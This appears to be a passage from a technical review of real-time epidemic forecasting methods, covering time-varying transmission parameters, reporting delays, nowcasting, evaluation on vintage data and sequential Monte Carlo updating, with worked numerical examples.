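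At a false-positive rate of 5%, the three best sources each detected 80% to 95% of the trends, with an average delay of under two weeks. These figures overstate their performance, because the team used the same three sources to decide when trends had begun. The gains from combining sources are more informative. Combining the three best improved detection by an average of only 2% over the best of them alone, but combining the four weakest improved it by 50%. Extra sources therefore help detection most where case counts are missing or unreliable.

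## Letting the model's parameters change as behaviour changes

Refitting the same model after a lasting change in behaviour will not repair the forecast if none of the model's parameter values describe the new behaviour. The forecaster has to let some parameter vary over time. Lin and colleagues did this by adding a distancing period. Other teams have used change points on known dates, a transmission rate that drifts every day, a moving window of data, or a separate behaviour level for each week. These methods differ in how fast they follow a change, how much they widen the forecast, and what they assume about transmission after the last report, when there are no data to correct a wrong assumption.

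### A second distancing period

Lin and colleagues wrote their equations so that the distancing setpoint could jump on a date $\tau_1$:

$$P(t) = \begin{cases} p_0 & \sigma \le t < \tau_1 \\ p_1 & t \ge \tau_1 \end{cases}$$

The speed at which behaviour moves towards the setpoint changes from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_1$ on the same day, and behaviour then shifts gradually as before. Adding the start date, setpoint and speed raises the number of estimated parameters from seven to ten.

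For Phoenix, with data up to 18 June 2020, the best estimate was that the setpoint fell from about 0.49 to about 0.38. Under the model's assumption about how well distancing works, this raises the average susceptible person's exposure by about 18%. With data up to 26 June, the estimated fall was from 0.55 to 0.34, which raises exposure by 37%. So by 18 June it was clear that the setpoint had fallen, but not by how much. The estimated start date of the change was 24 May in both fits. The setpoint estimate for the first period changed, even though that period had ended a month earlier, because the fit estimates all ten parameters together.

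The team used the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) to decide whether an area needed the second period. If $G$ is the gain in the best log-likelihood from the three extra parameters, and $n$ is the number of days of reports, the differences in favour of the second period are

$$\Delta\text{AIC} = 2G - 6, \qquad \Delta\text{BIC} = 2G - 3\ln n$$

With about 120 days of reports, the BIC penalty is roughly 14 points. Both differences therefore exceed the team's threshold of 10 only if $G$ is above 12, meaning the second period makes the observed reports more than 100,000 times as probable. Five areas passed with data up to 26 June. Boston's differences were strongly negative.

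| Area | AIC difference | BIC difference | First setpoint (95% interval) | Second setpoint (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 75 | 67 | 0.92 (0.81–0.97) | 0.69 (0.61–0.80) |
| Phoenix | 66 | 58 | 0.55 (0.43–0.73) | 0.34 (0.26–0.54) |
| Seattle | 55 | 46 | 0.82 (0.76–0.85) | 0.59 (0.48–0.68) |
| Houston | 50 | 42 | 0.49 (0.39–0.79) | 0.30 (0.20–0.56) |
| San Francisco | 20 | 12 | 0.36 (0.34–0.74) | 0.17 (0.07–0.63) |
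| Boston | −31 | −39 | 0.80 (0.69–0.85) | 0.18 (0.06–0.97) |

The AIC alone would have added a second period in four more areas: New York, Chicago, Dallas and Philadelphia.

The team's rule rejects the second period for Boston, but the size of the margin suggests a problem with the fit. The one-period model is a special case of the two-period model, in which the setpoint and speed don't change, so the two-period model's best fit can't be worse. This means $G$ can't be negative and the AIC difference can't fall below −6. Boston's −31 implies a $G$ of −12.5, so the two-period fit must have missed the best parameter values. The estimates of the first setpoint, 0.80 with two periods and 0.36 with one, also suggest this. Boston may still have needed only one period, but these scores don't establish that.

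The extra parameters make the estimates less certain. In San Francisco, the 95% interval for the first setpoint was 0.29 to 0.35 in the one-period model and 0.34 to 0.74 in the two-period model. Where the data show no clear change, the second setpoint is very uncertain, as in New York, where its interval ran from 0.11 to 0.83. Since the second period covers the latest days and all the days being forecast, this uncertainty carries over into the forecast.

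The method is also slow to respond. If reports started to grow 5% a day faster than the old trend, with New York's noise level, $G$ would reach 12 after about 13 days of reports. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because the refitted one-period model would fit part of the extra growth. By then the two-day alarm would probably have gone off too.

When forecasting, the model assumes that the newest setpoint is permanent and that people keep moving towards it. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1 per day and the relaxation began ten days ago, only 63% of the shift has happened, so the forecast includes further relaxation that is not yet in the data.

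### Change points on known dates

Dehning and colleagues let the transmission rate in their German model change up to three times. Each change takes a few days and has its own date, duration and new rate. They based their priors on government policy, expecting changes around 9, 16 and 23 March 2020, when Germany cancelled large events, closed schools and many shops, and banned most contacts, respectively. They expected each change to roughly halve the transmission rate, with wide uncertainty.

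| Period | Transmission rate per day | Daily growth | Estimated start (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.43 | 30% | – |
| After first change | 0.25 | 12% | 7 March (3–10 March) |
| After second change | 0.15 | 2% | 16 March (14–18 March) |
| After third change | 0.09 | −3% | 24 March (21–26 March) |

The dates match the policies closely, but the priors explain much of the match. The prior for the second date had a standard deviation of one day, so its 95% interval was already 14 to 18 March, the same as the posterior interval. The first date had a looser prior, and the reports did narrow its range. The team repeated the analysis with wider priors and got consistent results.

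To choose the number of changes, the team used leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts each day's count from all the other days. The score, where lower is better, was 927 with no changes, 819 with one, 796 with two and 787 with three. The scores for two and three changes differ by less than their standard error of 17, so the evidence for a third change is weak by this measure. The test also differs from forecasting, because a model that predicts a missing Tuesday can use Wednesday's count.

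The method responds faster to announcements than to data, because a change takes about two weeks to show up in reported cases, counting the reporting delay and about three days for behaviour to change. By 1 April, the team had evidence for the first two changes and had predicted the third from its prior alone. A forecaster who waited for the data would have kept projecting the second growth rate, 2% a day, while infections were already falling by 3% a day. After two weeks, that forecast would be twice the true number of infections. Dehning and colleagues suggest using the measured effects of past changes as priors for later ones. But a new policy may have a different effect from the old one, and the forecast cannot be corrected from case reports for two weeks.

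An abrupt change can also mislead a forecaster who looks only at recent growth. If the transmission rate drops overnight from 0.43 to 0.25, the same infectious people cause 42% fewer new infections the next day. New infections then grow by 12% a day but take four or five days to pass their old level, so until then the epidemic looks as if it is shrinking.

### A transmission rate that drifts every day

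A forecaster can also avoid dating changes altogether. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, examined the weekly forecasts that they had made during the Ebola epidemic in the Western Area of Sierra Leone in 2014 and 2015. Their model let the logarithm of the transmission rate $\beta_t$ follow a random walk:

$$d\log\beta_t = \sigma\, dW_t$$

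Here $W_t$ is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, and $\sigma$ is the volatility. In daily steps, each day's log rate equals the previous day's plus a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Modelling the logarithm keeps the rate positive. After $h$ days with no data, the log rate has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{h}$.

| Volatility per square-root day | Standard deviation after 7 days | Standard deviation after 14 days | 95% range of the rate after 14 days |
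|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Factor of 1.2 either way |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.19 | Factor of 1.4 either way |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.75 | Factor of 4.3 either way |

Volatility therefore controls both how quickly the estimate responds and how wide the forecast is. Germany's first change lowered the log rate by 0.54 within a few days. With a volatility of 0.05, that drop is four standard deviations of a week's change, so the estimate would lag well behind the real rate. A volatility of 0.20 makes such a drop unremarkable, but it also makes the two-week forecast too wide to use.

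The Ebola team estimated only four parameters from the data: the volatility, the initial reproduction number, the initial number of infectious people and the reporting noise. The volatility replaces separate parameters for the date, size and speed of each change. But it has the same value throughout the series, so one sudden change, such as a lockdown, raises the estimate and widens forecasts even in quiet weeks.

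Fitting also takes more computation, because the sampler has to explore possible paths of the transmission rate as well as the fixed parameters. The resulting estimates can be very uncertain. In early November 2014, the median estimate of the reproduction number was 1.3, with a 90% credible interval of 0.4 to 3.7, which includes both rapid decline and rapid growth.

*Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* uses the same equation and notes that the most likely rate on any day is the previous day's. In the Ebola epidemic, the reproduction number fell from a median of 2.9 in August to 1.3 in early November, 0.9 in early December and 0.6 in early January. The random walk followed the decline each time the team refitted the model, but it did not project the decline forward.

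Other kinds of drift make other assumptions. Temfack and Wyse (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, used a second-order random walk for susceptibility in four age groups in Ireland:

$$\log\beta_t = 2\log\beta_{t-1} - \log\beta_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ is a group's susceptibility and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The most likely next value continues the latest change, so a rate that rose by 2% yesterday will probably rise by about 2% today. This walk was chosen because it gives smoother estimates than the first-order walk. In a forecast, however, it would extend the latest slope, including any part that came from noise.

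*An approximate diffusion process for environmental stochasticity in infectious disease transmission modelling* discusses another option, an autoregressive process, which pulls the rate back towards an average. This process suits a forecaster who expects changes in behaviour to be temporary.

### A moving window that keeps some memory

In *Bayesian sequential data assimilation for COVID-19 forecasting* (2021), Daza–Torres, Capistrán and colleagues kept the parameters constant within each fit but used only recent data. For Mexico City, they fitted the model to confirmed cases and deaths from a window of about five weeks, which they moved forward every week. They reasoned that data more than a month old should matter less for current forecasts, and that fitting the whole epidemic adds computation for little benefit.

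Dropping old data throws away information about how many people have already had the disease. The team put this back through the prior:

1. Fit the model to the current window with MCMC.
2. Use the posterior samples to run the model to the date on which the next window starts.
3. Fit a standard distribution to the simulated number of people in each compartment on that date. This becomes the prior for the next window's starting state.
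4. Build the prior for the parameters from their last posterior, allowing some drift.

The method estimates eight quantities in each window: the starting sizes of five compartments, the contact rate, the share of the population taking part in the epidemic, and the share of detected cases who die. Because it estimates the starting sizes, it can raise its estimate of current infections without changing the transmission rate, which Lin and colleagues' model can't do.

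How fast the method responds depends mainly on the window's length. A change in the last week of a five-week window affects only a fifth of the data, so the estimated contact rate mostly reflects the earlier weeks. The forecast then keeps this rate constant.

Lin and colleagues decided against the kind of approximation used in step 3. The approximation's errors can build up from window to window, and the Mexico City series had reached its 40th forecast by mid-January 2021.

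The windows also overlap. When a five-week window moves forward by one week, the old and new windows share four weeks of reports. Those reports have already shaped the prior for the new starting state, and they enter the likelihood again, which tends to make the credible intervals too narrow. Loosening the prior for the parameters offsets some of this, but the forecaster can't easily tell how much.

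The first Mexico City forecast was too high and very uncertain. Later forecasts came closer to the reports, and their intervals narrowed. The team showed this with plots but gave no forecast scores, so it is unclear whether the narrower intervals contained the right share of later reports.

### A behaviour level for every week

A group at the University of Warwick estimated behaviour in England directly. *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* (Keeling, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes their compartmental model, which has 21 age groups in each of seven regions. A precautionary-behaviour level $\phi$ between 0 and 1 scales how much people mix. At 0, mixing is at its pre-pandemic level. At 1, mixing at work and in other public settings is at its lowest, and household mixing is higher because people stay at home. School contacts follow the dates when schools actually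 opened and closed.

The fit estimates a new value of $\phi$ each week for each of the seven regions, so a year of data adds 364 values. A shared prior links the parameters across regions, so data from one region inform the estimates in the others. The team refitted the model once or twice a week during the pandemic and started each run from the previous MCMC chains, as in Lin and colleagues' warm start.

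A weekly level can follow a lockdown that begins on a known Monday as easily as a slow loss of caution over two months. How quickly the model detects either change depends on the data. The model fits hospital admissions, hospital and intensive-care occupancy, deaths and community test results. People are admitted a week or more after infection, so the data provide very little evidence about the latest one or two values of $\phi$.

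The team also assumed Poisson noise for the counts, which is much smaller than the noise in Lin and colleagues' case reports. With so little assumed noise and a free value each week, the estimates will follow the data closely and may mistake some reporting noise for changes in behaviour. The team's check against outside evidence is therefore useful. The estimated trends agreed closely with Google's mobility data and a survey of people's contacts. They need not match exactly, because $\phi$ also reflects how people behave when they meet and whether infected people get tested and isolate.

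### Who decides that something has changed

Lin and colleagues decided by hand when to add a period. Repeated anomalies in Phoenix led them to try one, and the information criteria then supported it. An automatic system could fit both versions every day and switch when both criteria passed the threshold. The ten-parameter version needs about 40% more iterations, so fitting both would take about 2.4 times as much computation as fitting the basic model alone. The system would also need a check for failed fits like Boston's, and it would have to make the same decision again for the third period.

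Dehning and colleagues used the dates of government restrictions to time changes in the model's parameters. This works when a country imposes restrictions on a few announced dates, but gradual changes in behaviour have no specific date. The team gave people growing tired of restrictions as an example of a change better modelled as continuous drift.

Both approaches become impractical for a forecaster covering hundreds of places. In *A COVID‐19 model for local authorities of the United Kingdom*, Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2022) built a model for daily updating and let the reproduction number follow a random walk. Some critics wanted the model to include data on restrictions. In *Authors' reply to the discussion* (2022), the team agreed this would be ideal. But rules varied across the country and often had no exact precedent, so someone would have had to collect and verify them every day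 for almost 400 areas, and adjust the model frequently.

With a random walk, the modeller doesn't have to decide when behaviour has changed, because the estimated rate can always change. The modeller still has to choose how to model the rate's volatility, such as whether it is constant and whether all areas share it. With a moving window, the equivalent choice is the window's length.

### Assumptions about the next two weeks

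A forecaster can fit past data with a flexible model and then use any rule for how its parameters change during the forecast. Funk and colleagues tried several rules with the same fits. Some versions continued the random walk through the forecast. Others held the transmission rate at its last estimated value. Still others used its average over the last few weeks, because the last value may rest on too little data. Gaglione and colleagues explicitly separate fitting from forecasting. Their infection and recovery rates move at random between preset values while the method follows the epidemic, but the forecast may use a different rule.

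The choice of rule matters a lot even over two weeks. Suppose the recovery rate is 0.10 per day, and the transmission rate has risen steadily from 0.10 to 0.14 over the last two weeks. If few people are immune, the rules give these forecasts:

| Rule for the next 14 days | Average transmission rate | Infectious people after 14 days, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the average of the last two weeks | 0.12 | 1.3 times |
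| Keep the last value | 0.14 | 1.8 times |
| Continue the random walk, volatility 0.05 | Centred on 0.14 | 1.8 times (95% range 1.2 to 2.7) |
| Continue the rising trend | 0.16 | 2.3 times |

Keeping the last value and continuing the walk give the same central forecast. The first adds no uncertainty about future behaviour, so its interval covers only uncertainty about today's estimates and noise in the reports. If behaviour does change, the interval will be too narrow. The walk's interval includes that uncertainty, although its width depends on volatility estimated from past weeks, when behaviour may have changed less.

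Keeping the latest value is a sensible default when the forecaster knows nothing about what will change. Its weakness showed in England in December 2021, when the Omicron variant arrived. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) reviews the Warwick model's projections. One set used data up to mid-December and assumed that Omicron was half as likely as the earlier Delta variant to put an infected person in hospital. The projected peak in daily hospital admissions was 13,600 with the weakest controls considered, and the projected January peak was about 1,850 with the strongest. This sevenfold difference came entirely from assumptions about how people would behave.

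The team's projections in early January still relied on fits from 17 December and assumed no change in behaviour, because the government had not changed its policy. When the team later fitted more complete data, they found that precautionary behaviour had shifted substantially during December. Keeling and Dyson conclude that some of their scenarios had matched the real peak, and that the difficulty was choosing among them, which largely meant guessing future behaviour correctly. These projections looked several weeks ahead, so errors in the behavioural assumption had more time to grow than in a two-week forecast.

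### When the change isn't behaviour

All five methods attribute a change in transmission to behaviour, or to a rate that represents it. But case counts also change when testing, the virus or immunity changes, and a flexible parameter will absorb any of these effects. *Estimating the probability of demonstrating vaccine efficacy in the declining Ebola epidemic* acknowledges that its drifting transmission rate would also absorb any change in how long people stay infectious.

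This does little harm to a short forecast if the hidden change continues at the same pace, but it causes errors when the change stops. In the earlier example of a rising detection rate, reports grew by 1.4% a day while infections held steady. If testing then stops improving, a model that fits the growth as relaxed distancing will predict further growth, and its forecast will be about 20% too high after two weeks. The estimated drop in Phoenix's setpoint could include an effect of this kind, since Lin and colleagues assumed constant detection. Surveys that test people whether or not they feel ill can separate changes in testing from changes in transmission, and Mishra and colleagues used survey data to estimate how the reported share of infections changed.

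A new variant leads to the opposite error, because a forecast that keeps today's transmission rate will be too low while the variant spreads. Keeling and colleagues estimated that the Alpha variant was 52% more transmissible than the original virus, and that Delta was 71% more transmissible than Alpha. If Alpha causes 20% of infections, average transmission is about 10% higher than with the original virus alone. When its share reaches 50%, average transmission is 26% higher, even if nobody has changed their behaviour. The Warwick team modelled each variant separately and tracked the variants' shares through a common PCR test that detects one gene in the original virus and Delta but not in Alpha.

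Immunity is harder to separate from behaviour, because a fall in either contacts or the number of susceptible people slows the epidemic. Daza-Torres and colleagues could distinguish the contact rate from the size of the participating population only near or after a local peak. Keeling and Dyson found a similar limit in simulated SIR epidemics that peaked on day 50. With hospital data up to day 40, they could reliably estimate only the growth rate. Even with later data, they could estimate the product of the share of people susceptible at the start and the share of infections that lead to hospital admission, but not either share separately.

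Fitting to hospital admissions avoids most of the trouble with testing, but the results then depend on how severe the disease is. On 23 December 2021, the UK government's scientific advisers saw two estimates of Omicron's risk of hospital admission relative to Delta's: 20% from South African data and 65% to 89% from British data. For the same number of admissions, the lower estimate implies three to four and a half times as many infections, and therefore many more people who would soon be immune.

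## Late, revised and uneven reports

A refit detects a change in transmission mainly from the newest reports, which are also the least reliable. Some of the latest cases are still missing, and some of the new reports are of infections from weeks ago. The date the agency attaches to each case determines which of these problems the forecaster faces.

### Report date and event date

Counts by report date record how many cases entered the system on a given day. Yesterday's total is close to final, which makes these counts convenient for daily work, but each total mixes cases from many earlier days. Lin and colleagues used these counts, downloading them at varying times of day.

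Backlogs distort these counts. Suppose a flat epidemic produces 1,000 reports a day, and a laboratory that handles a tenth of them stops reporting for a week. Reports drop to 900 a day, then jump to 1,700 on the day the laboratory clears its backlog, even though transmission has not changed.

Weekends distort daily counts. In the 13 US states that Nouvellet studied, reports were lowest on Sundays and Mondays and highest on Thursdays and Fridays. A flat epidemic might have 80% of its average count on Sundays and Mondays, 95% on Tuesdays, 105% on Wednesdays and Saturdays, 120% on Thursdays and 115% on Fridays. A straight line through the logarithms of the last seven counts would then give growth of 4.8% a day if the window ends on a Friday, and a decline of 4.3% a day if it ends on a Monday. The two-week forecast would be 2.3 times the true level on Friday and less than half of it on Monday.

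Counts by event date assign each case to the day when symptoms began, the patient gave a sample or a hospital admitted them. They follow the epidemic more closely than counts by report date, and cases from a cleared backlog are added to their event dates. But counts for the latest days are incomplete until the remaining reports arrive. Counts by event date can also have a weekly cycle. In the UK, which counted cases by sample date, the numbers were low from Friday to Sunday.

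### A flat epidemic that seems to halve every four days

Suppose 1,000 people a day develop symptoms and all of them eventually appear in the records. So far the records include 85% of the cases from two days ago, 60% of yesterday's and 30% of today's. The last seven daily counts are then 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 850, 600 and 300.

The slope of a line through their logarithms, with days numbered from −3 to 3, is

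$$\hat g = \frac{1 \times \ln 0.85 + 2 \times \ln 0.60 + 3 \times \ln 0.30}{28} = \frac{-4.80}{28} = -0.17$$

The epidemic appears to halve every four days. Today's count causes three quarters of this false decline because it is the least complete and has the most weight in the slope estimate. An epidemic growing by 10% a day would appear to be shrinking by 7% a day.

Refitting tomorrow doesn't help, because today's count will have risen from 30% to 60% complete, but the newest count will be only 30% complete, so the model will forecast a collapse again. The missing cases also delay the two-day alarm. If cases suddenly doubled to 2,000 a day, the two newest counts would be 1,200 and 600, both well below the upper limit of 1,645 in the earlier New York example.

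The simplest remedy is to leave out the last few days. In the table, the window stays seven days long but ends earlier. The last column shows how far noise alone could throw off the forecast if daily counts scatter by about 20%.

| Days left out | Estimated growth per day | Forecast for two weeks from today | 95% range from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.171 | 42 | Factor of 3.6 |
| 1 | −0.066 | 275 | Factor of 3.8 |
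| 2 | −0.017 | 702 | Factor of 4.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,000 | Factor of 4.4 |

Leaving out the latest three days removes the bias, but the forecast must then reach 17 days past its last data point instead of 14, and it reflects any real change three days later. Leaving out too few days is worse, because a count that is 85% complete still lowers the two-week forecast by 30%.

### Putting delays and weekdays into the model

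Instead of discarding data, the forecaster can model how infections turn into reports. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Temfack and Wyse included a reporting delay in their Irish model. For one age group, the expected number of reports on day $t$ is

$$\mu_t = \rho \sum_{\tau=1}^{m} I_{t-\tau}\, f_\tau$$

where $I_{t-\tau}$ is the number of infections $\tau$ days earlier, $f_\tau$ is the probability that a report arrives $\tau$ days after infection, and $\rho$ is the share of infections that testing finds. This sum is called a convolution. The delay distribution $f$ combines an incubation period averaging three days with two days from symptoms to report.

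The formula suits counts by report date. For counts by event date, the model multiplies the expected final count for each day by the share that should have been reported by now. In the example above, it would predict 300 reported cases for today if the true number were 1,000, so a count of 300 would not be evidence of a decline.

Both versions need an accurate delay distribution, and delays change when laboratories are overwhelmed. With an average delay of five days, reports have arrived for only about half of the detectable infections from five days ago, and for hardly any of yesterday's. The estimate for the last few days therefore depends largely on the model's assumption about how transmission changes.

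It is uncertain how much correcting for reporting delays improves forecasts. *Reporting delays* (2023) removed delays from counts of infected, recovered and dead people before fitting a simple compartmental model, and found that this could cut the forecast error by 50% at best.

Weekday multipliers deal with the weekly cycle. The expected count becomes $\omega_{d(t)}\,\mu_t$, where $\omega_d$ is the multiplier for weekday $d$. Temfack and Wyse calculated the multipliers directly from past reports $C_s$ over 16 complete weeks:

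$$\omega_d = \frac{7 \sum_{s:\,d(s)=d} C_s}{\sum_s C_s}$$

A weekday with a fifth of all reports gets a multiplier of 1.4, and the seven multipliers average 1.

This takes almost no computing, but growth can look like a weekday effect. If reporting were even and cases grew by 5% a day for all 16 weeks, the last day of each week would get a multiplier about a third higher than the first. The alternative is to estimate the multipliers with the rest of the model, as *A Primer on Inference and Prediction With Epidemic Renewal Models* does for New Zealand cases in 2024. That adds six parameters, because the seventh follows from the other six. Temfack and Wyse decided against it for their age-structured model because it would make the model more complex and might confuse reporting patterns with real changes in transmission.

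Either way, the multipliers assume that the weekly pattern is stable. In Nouvellet's 13 states, reports were lowest on Tuesdays in spring 2020, on Sundays and Mondays for most of the next 18 months, and on Saturdays during the Omicron wave.

A rolling seven-day sum removes the weekly cycle without multipliers. White and León (2026) used one in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* before measuring how predictable hospital admissions were. But the sum is centred three days in the past, and sums for consecutive days share six days of data, so a likelihood that treats them as independent would count most reports several times.

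### Nowcasting before forecasting

A nowcast estimates what the recent counts will be once all reports are in. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026), in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, calculated theirs from a reporting triangle, a table with one row for each period and one column for each length of delay. The newest rows have the fewest filled cells. If $x_{t,d}$ is the number of cases from period $t$ that arrive with delay $d$, then

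$$\hat\theta_d = \frac{\sum_t x_{t,d}}{\sum_t x_{t,\le d-1}}$$

is the number of new arrivals at delay $d$ for each case already on record, averaged over recent periods for which both numbers are known.

In the flat epidemic, a day's total rises from 300 to 600, then 850, then 1,000. The three factors are 300/300 = 1, 250/600 = 0.42 and 150/850 = 0.18. Applying them in turn to today's 300 cases adds 300, 250 and 150, which gives the correct total of 1,000.

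The nowcast's accuracy depends on the factors. If a public holiday means that the records hold 20% of today's cases instead of 30%, the nowcast will be 667 when the true count is 1,000. Wolffram and colleagues therefore estimated a range from the errors of past nowcasts. This required about 30 weeks of data snapshots, but many agencies overwrite old figures.

The forecast also has to include the nowcast's uncertainty. Wolffram and colleagues turned each nowcast into 39 possible versions of the recent counts, ran the forecasting model on each version and averaged the resulting distributions. Repeating the forecast this way takes little computing for a quick statistical model. With an MCMC refit like Lin and colleagues', it would raise the number of model solutions per area from 400,000 to 15.6 million a day. Including the reporting delay in the likelihood avoids the extra runs, but each forecasting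 team then has to build the delay into its own model.

Wolffram and colleagues tested the method on weekly German hospital admissions for severe acute respiratory infections between November 2023 and September 2024. The first release for a week included about 75% of the final number. Forecasts based on nowcasts were better than those based on raw counts or on counts without the last week, especially one or two weeks ahead. At three and four weeks, one of the three forecasting models did slightly better without the last week.

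The nowcasts were also nearly as useful as the final data. Two of the models did slightly worse at some horizons with the final data, possibly because the nowcasts' uncertainty had widened intervals that were otherwise too narrow. The test covers a single season of one national series, and its counts were far more complete than today's count in the example, which is 30% complete.

### When reporting habits change

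Nowcasts fail when reporting delays stop resembling past delays. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* describes several such failures. In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony reported fewer of their admissions promptly, and most nowcasts were too low. The same happened across the country after Easter 2022. In Bremen, nowcasts from early January 2022 were too high because the authorities later deleted some admissions that had probably been recorded by mistake.

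*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes the German group's real-time forecasting that winter, which covered visits to general practitioners, hospital admissions, and confirmed influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) cases. Agencies revised all of these series after publication, so the group combined its forecasting models with a nowcasting step. Eight models produced nowcasts and forecasts for the visits and admissions. The nowcasts were convincing overall, and most forecasting models beat simple benchmarks, but Christmas break effects made some models' nowcasts too high in early January.

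A skipped data release can inflate later nowcasts. Suppose 750 of a week's 1,000 admissions normally appear in the first release, 200 in the second and 50 in the third. The first factor, the ratio of second-release to first-release admissions, is then 200/750 = 0.27. If there is no release at Christmas, that week has no first-release admissions and 950 in the second. If it is one of 15 weeks used to estimate the factor, the factor rises to 0.36, and the nowcast for a later, normal week becomes 1,071 instead of 1,000.

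Wolffram and colleagues' method leaves out weeks with no first release, which prevents this error, but it can't correct for people who put off seeing a doctor until January. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports a two-week pause in forecasting over Christmas.

### Testing on the data as they stood

To find out how well a method would have worked, a forecaster has to rerun it on the figures available on each date. In the flat epidemic, a refit on the revised data would forecast 1,000 cases and look perfect, but a refit on the data available that day would have forecast 42.

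*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) measured this effect in a published result. Another team had reported in *Nature* that programs written by its AI system forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2024/25 better than the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Their weighted interval score (WIS), an error measure that penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss, was 11% lower. But the programs had used revised data, while the CDC's forecasters had worked with the figures available at the time.

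Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the last available count later changed. A relative score below 1 means the new method did better.

| Later revision of the last count | Share of forecasts | New method's WIS relative to the CDC's |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

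Where the data barely changed, the two were equally good. The nine comparisons with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the total difference, and the forecasts dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28%. The advantage therefore came mostly from knowing the corrected figures. The AI system had still matched the CDC's forecast, and a revised version that competed in real time in 2025/26 came first for all three diseases it covered.

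Bracher and Funk recommend testing methods on future data, with each forecast submitted before the outcome is known. Archived snapshots are the next best option, although developers who know how a season turned out may still choose methods that happen to suit it, a risk Wolffram and colleagues acknowledged in their own study. The evaluator must also choose which version of the data to treat as the truth. Wolffram and colleagues used the figure published four weeks after each week's first release, so every week had the same time for corrections.

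A smaller leak can come from any quantity calculated once for the whole series. Temfack and Wyse calculated their weekday multipliers from the last 16 weeks of a study that ran from 1 March to 17 July 2022. Their estimates for March therefore used reporting patterns from 28 March onwards, which were not yet known. They acknowledge this and say that a live system would recalculate the multipliers every day. Their two-week forecast from 17 July is unaffected, because all 16 weeks came before it, but the estimates for earlier dates are slightly better informed than real-time ones would have been, especially as Ireland changed its testing rules during the study.

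### Daily counts or weekly totals

Weekly totals avoid the weekday cycle and smooth over short backlogs. They can also estimate a steady growth rate almost as precisely as daily counts. If the noise is independent from day to day and the window has $w$ days, weekly totals increase the variance of the estimated growth rate by a factor of about

$$\frac{w^2 - 1}{w^2 - 49}$$

With four weeks of data, using weekly totals instead of daily counts makes the standard error only 3% larger. With two weeks, it is 15% larger. With one week, there is only one total, so no estimate is possible. Daily counts are therefore most useful early in an outbreak or soon after a change in transmission, when only a few days of data are relevant.

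Nouvellet's comparison of the 13 states fits this pattern. The method splits each weekly total evenly over seven days, then alternates between estimating the growth rate and redistributing the cases to match it until the numbers stop changing. Over the two years, forecasts from the reconstructed counts were as good overall as those from the real daily counts, but they were worse in spring 2020. The comparison scored forecasts of weekly totals, so it can't show whether daily data improve the forecast for a particular day. Both versions also used data up to the same date, whereas an agency that publishes once a week leaves forecasters with figures up to a week older.

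Daily counts can be worse than weekly ones if the forecaster ignores the weekend effect. In simulations from *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data*, counts reconstructed from weekly totals gave better estimates of the reproduction number than daily reports with weekend effects. However, the reconstructed counts could not show a change in transmission partway through a week.

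A forecaster with weekly data can still use a daily model by adding up its expected counts for seven days and comparing the sum with the reported total. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) describes a method that does this. This is useful in the United States because a national programme of daily hospital reporting ended in May 2024. On simulated influenza data, the estimates from weekly totals were almost the same as those from daily counts, but the method may need to smooth the estimates more because it has only a seventh as many data points.

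A model that also runs in weekly steps loses more. Epinowcast's *Temporal aggregation guide* compares four nowcasting models on six weeks of German COVID-19 hospital data that end near a turning point. The weekly model was fitted to only four totals and continued the rising trend. Its error was about two to four times that of the three models with daily steps, two of which received new reports only on Wednesdays. The weekly model took about one second to fit, compared with 21 to 58 seconds for the others. The comparison covers only a few weeks of one series.

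## Updating without starting again: sequential Monte Carlo and other shortcuts

A daily refit analyses the whole series again, although only one report is new. Using yesterday's posterior as today's prior would avoid this. If $y_{1:t}$ stands for all reports up to day $t$, then

$$p(\theta \mid y_{1:t}) \propto p(\theta \mid y_{1:t-1})\; p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, \theta)$$

The last factor is the likelihood of today's report, which in Lin and colleagues' model is a single negative binomial probability.

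MCMC can't use this formula directly because yesterday's run left only a list of samples. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps these samples as weighted particles and updates the weights when a new report arrives.

### Four particles over two days

Suppose four particles stand for growth of 0%, 5%, 10% and 15% a day and start with equal weights. When a report comes in, the forecaster works out how probable it is under each growth rate, multiplies each weight by that likelihood, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the result.

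| Daily growth | Starting weight | Likelihood, day 1 | Weight after day 1 | Likelihood, day 2 | Weight after day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.865 |
| 15% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.014 |

The weighted average growth rate is 7.5% after day 1 and 9.4% after day 2. The second update doesn't reuse the first report, because the weights already include its effect. In a deterministic model, each particle also stores the current number of people in each compartment, so the computer runs the model forward by only one day for each update.

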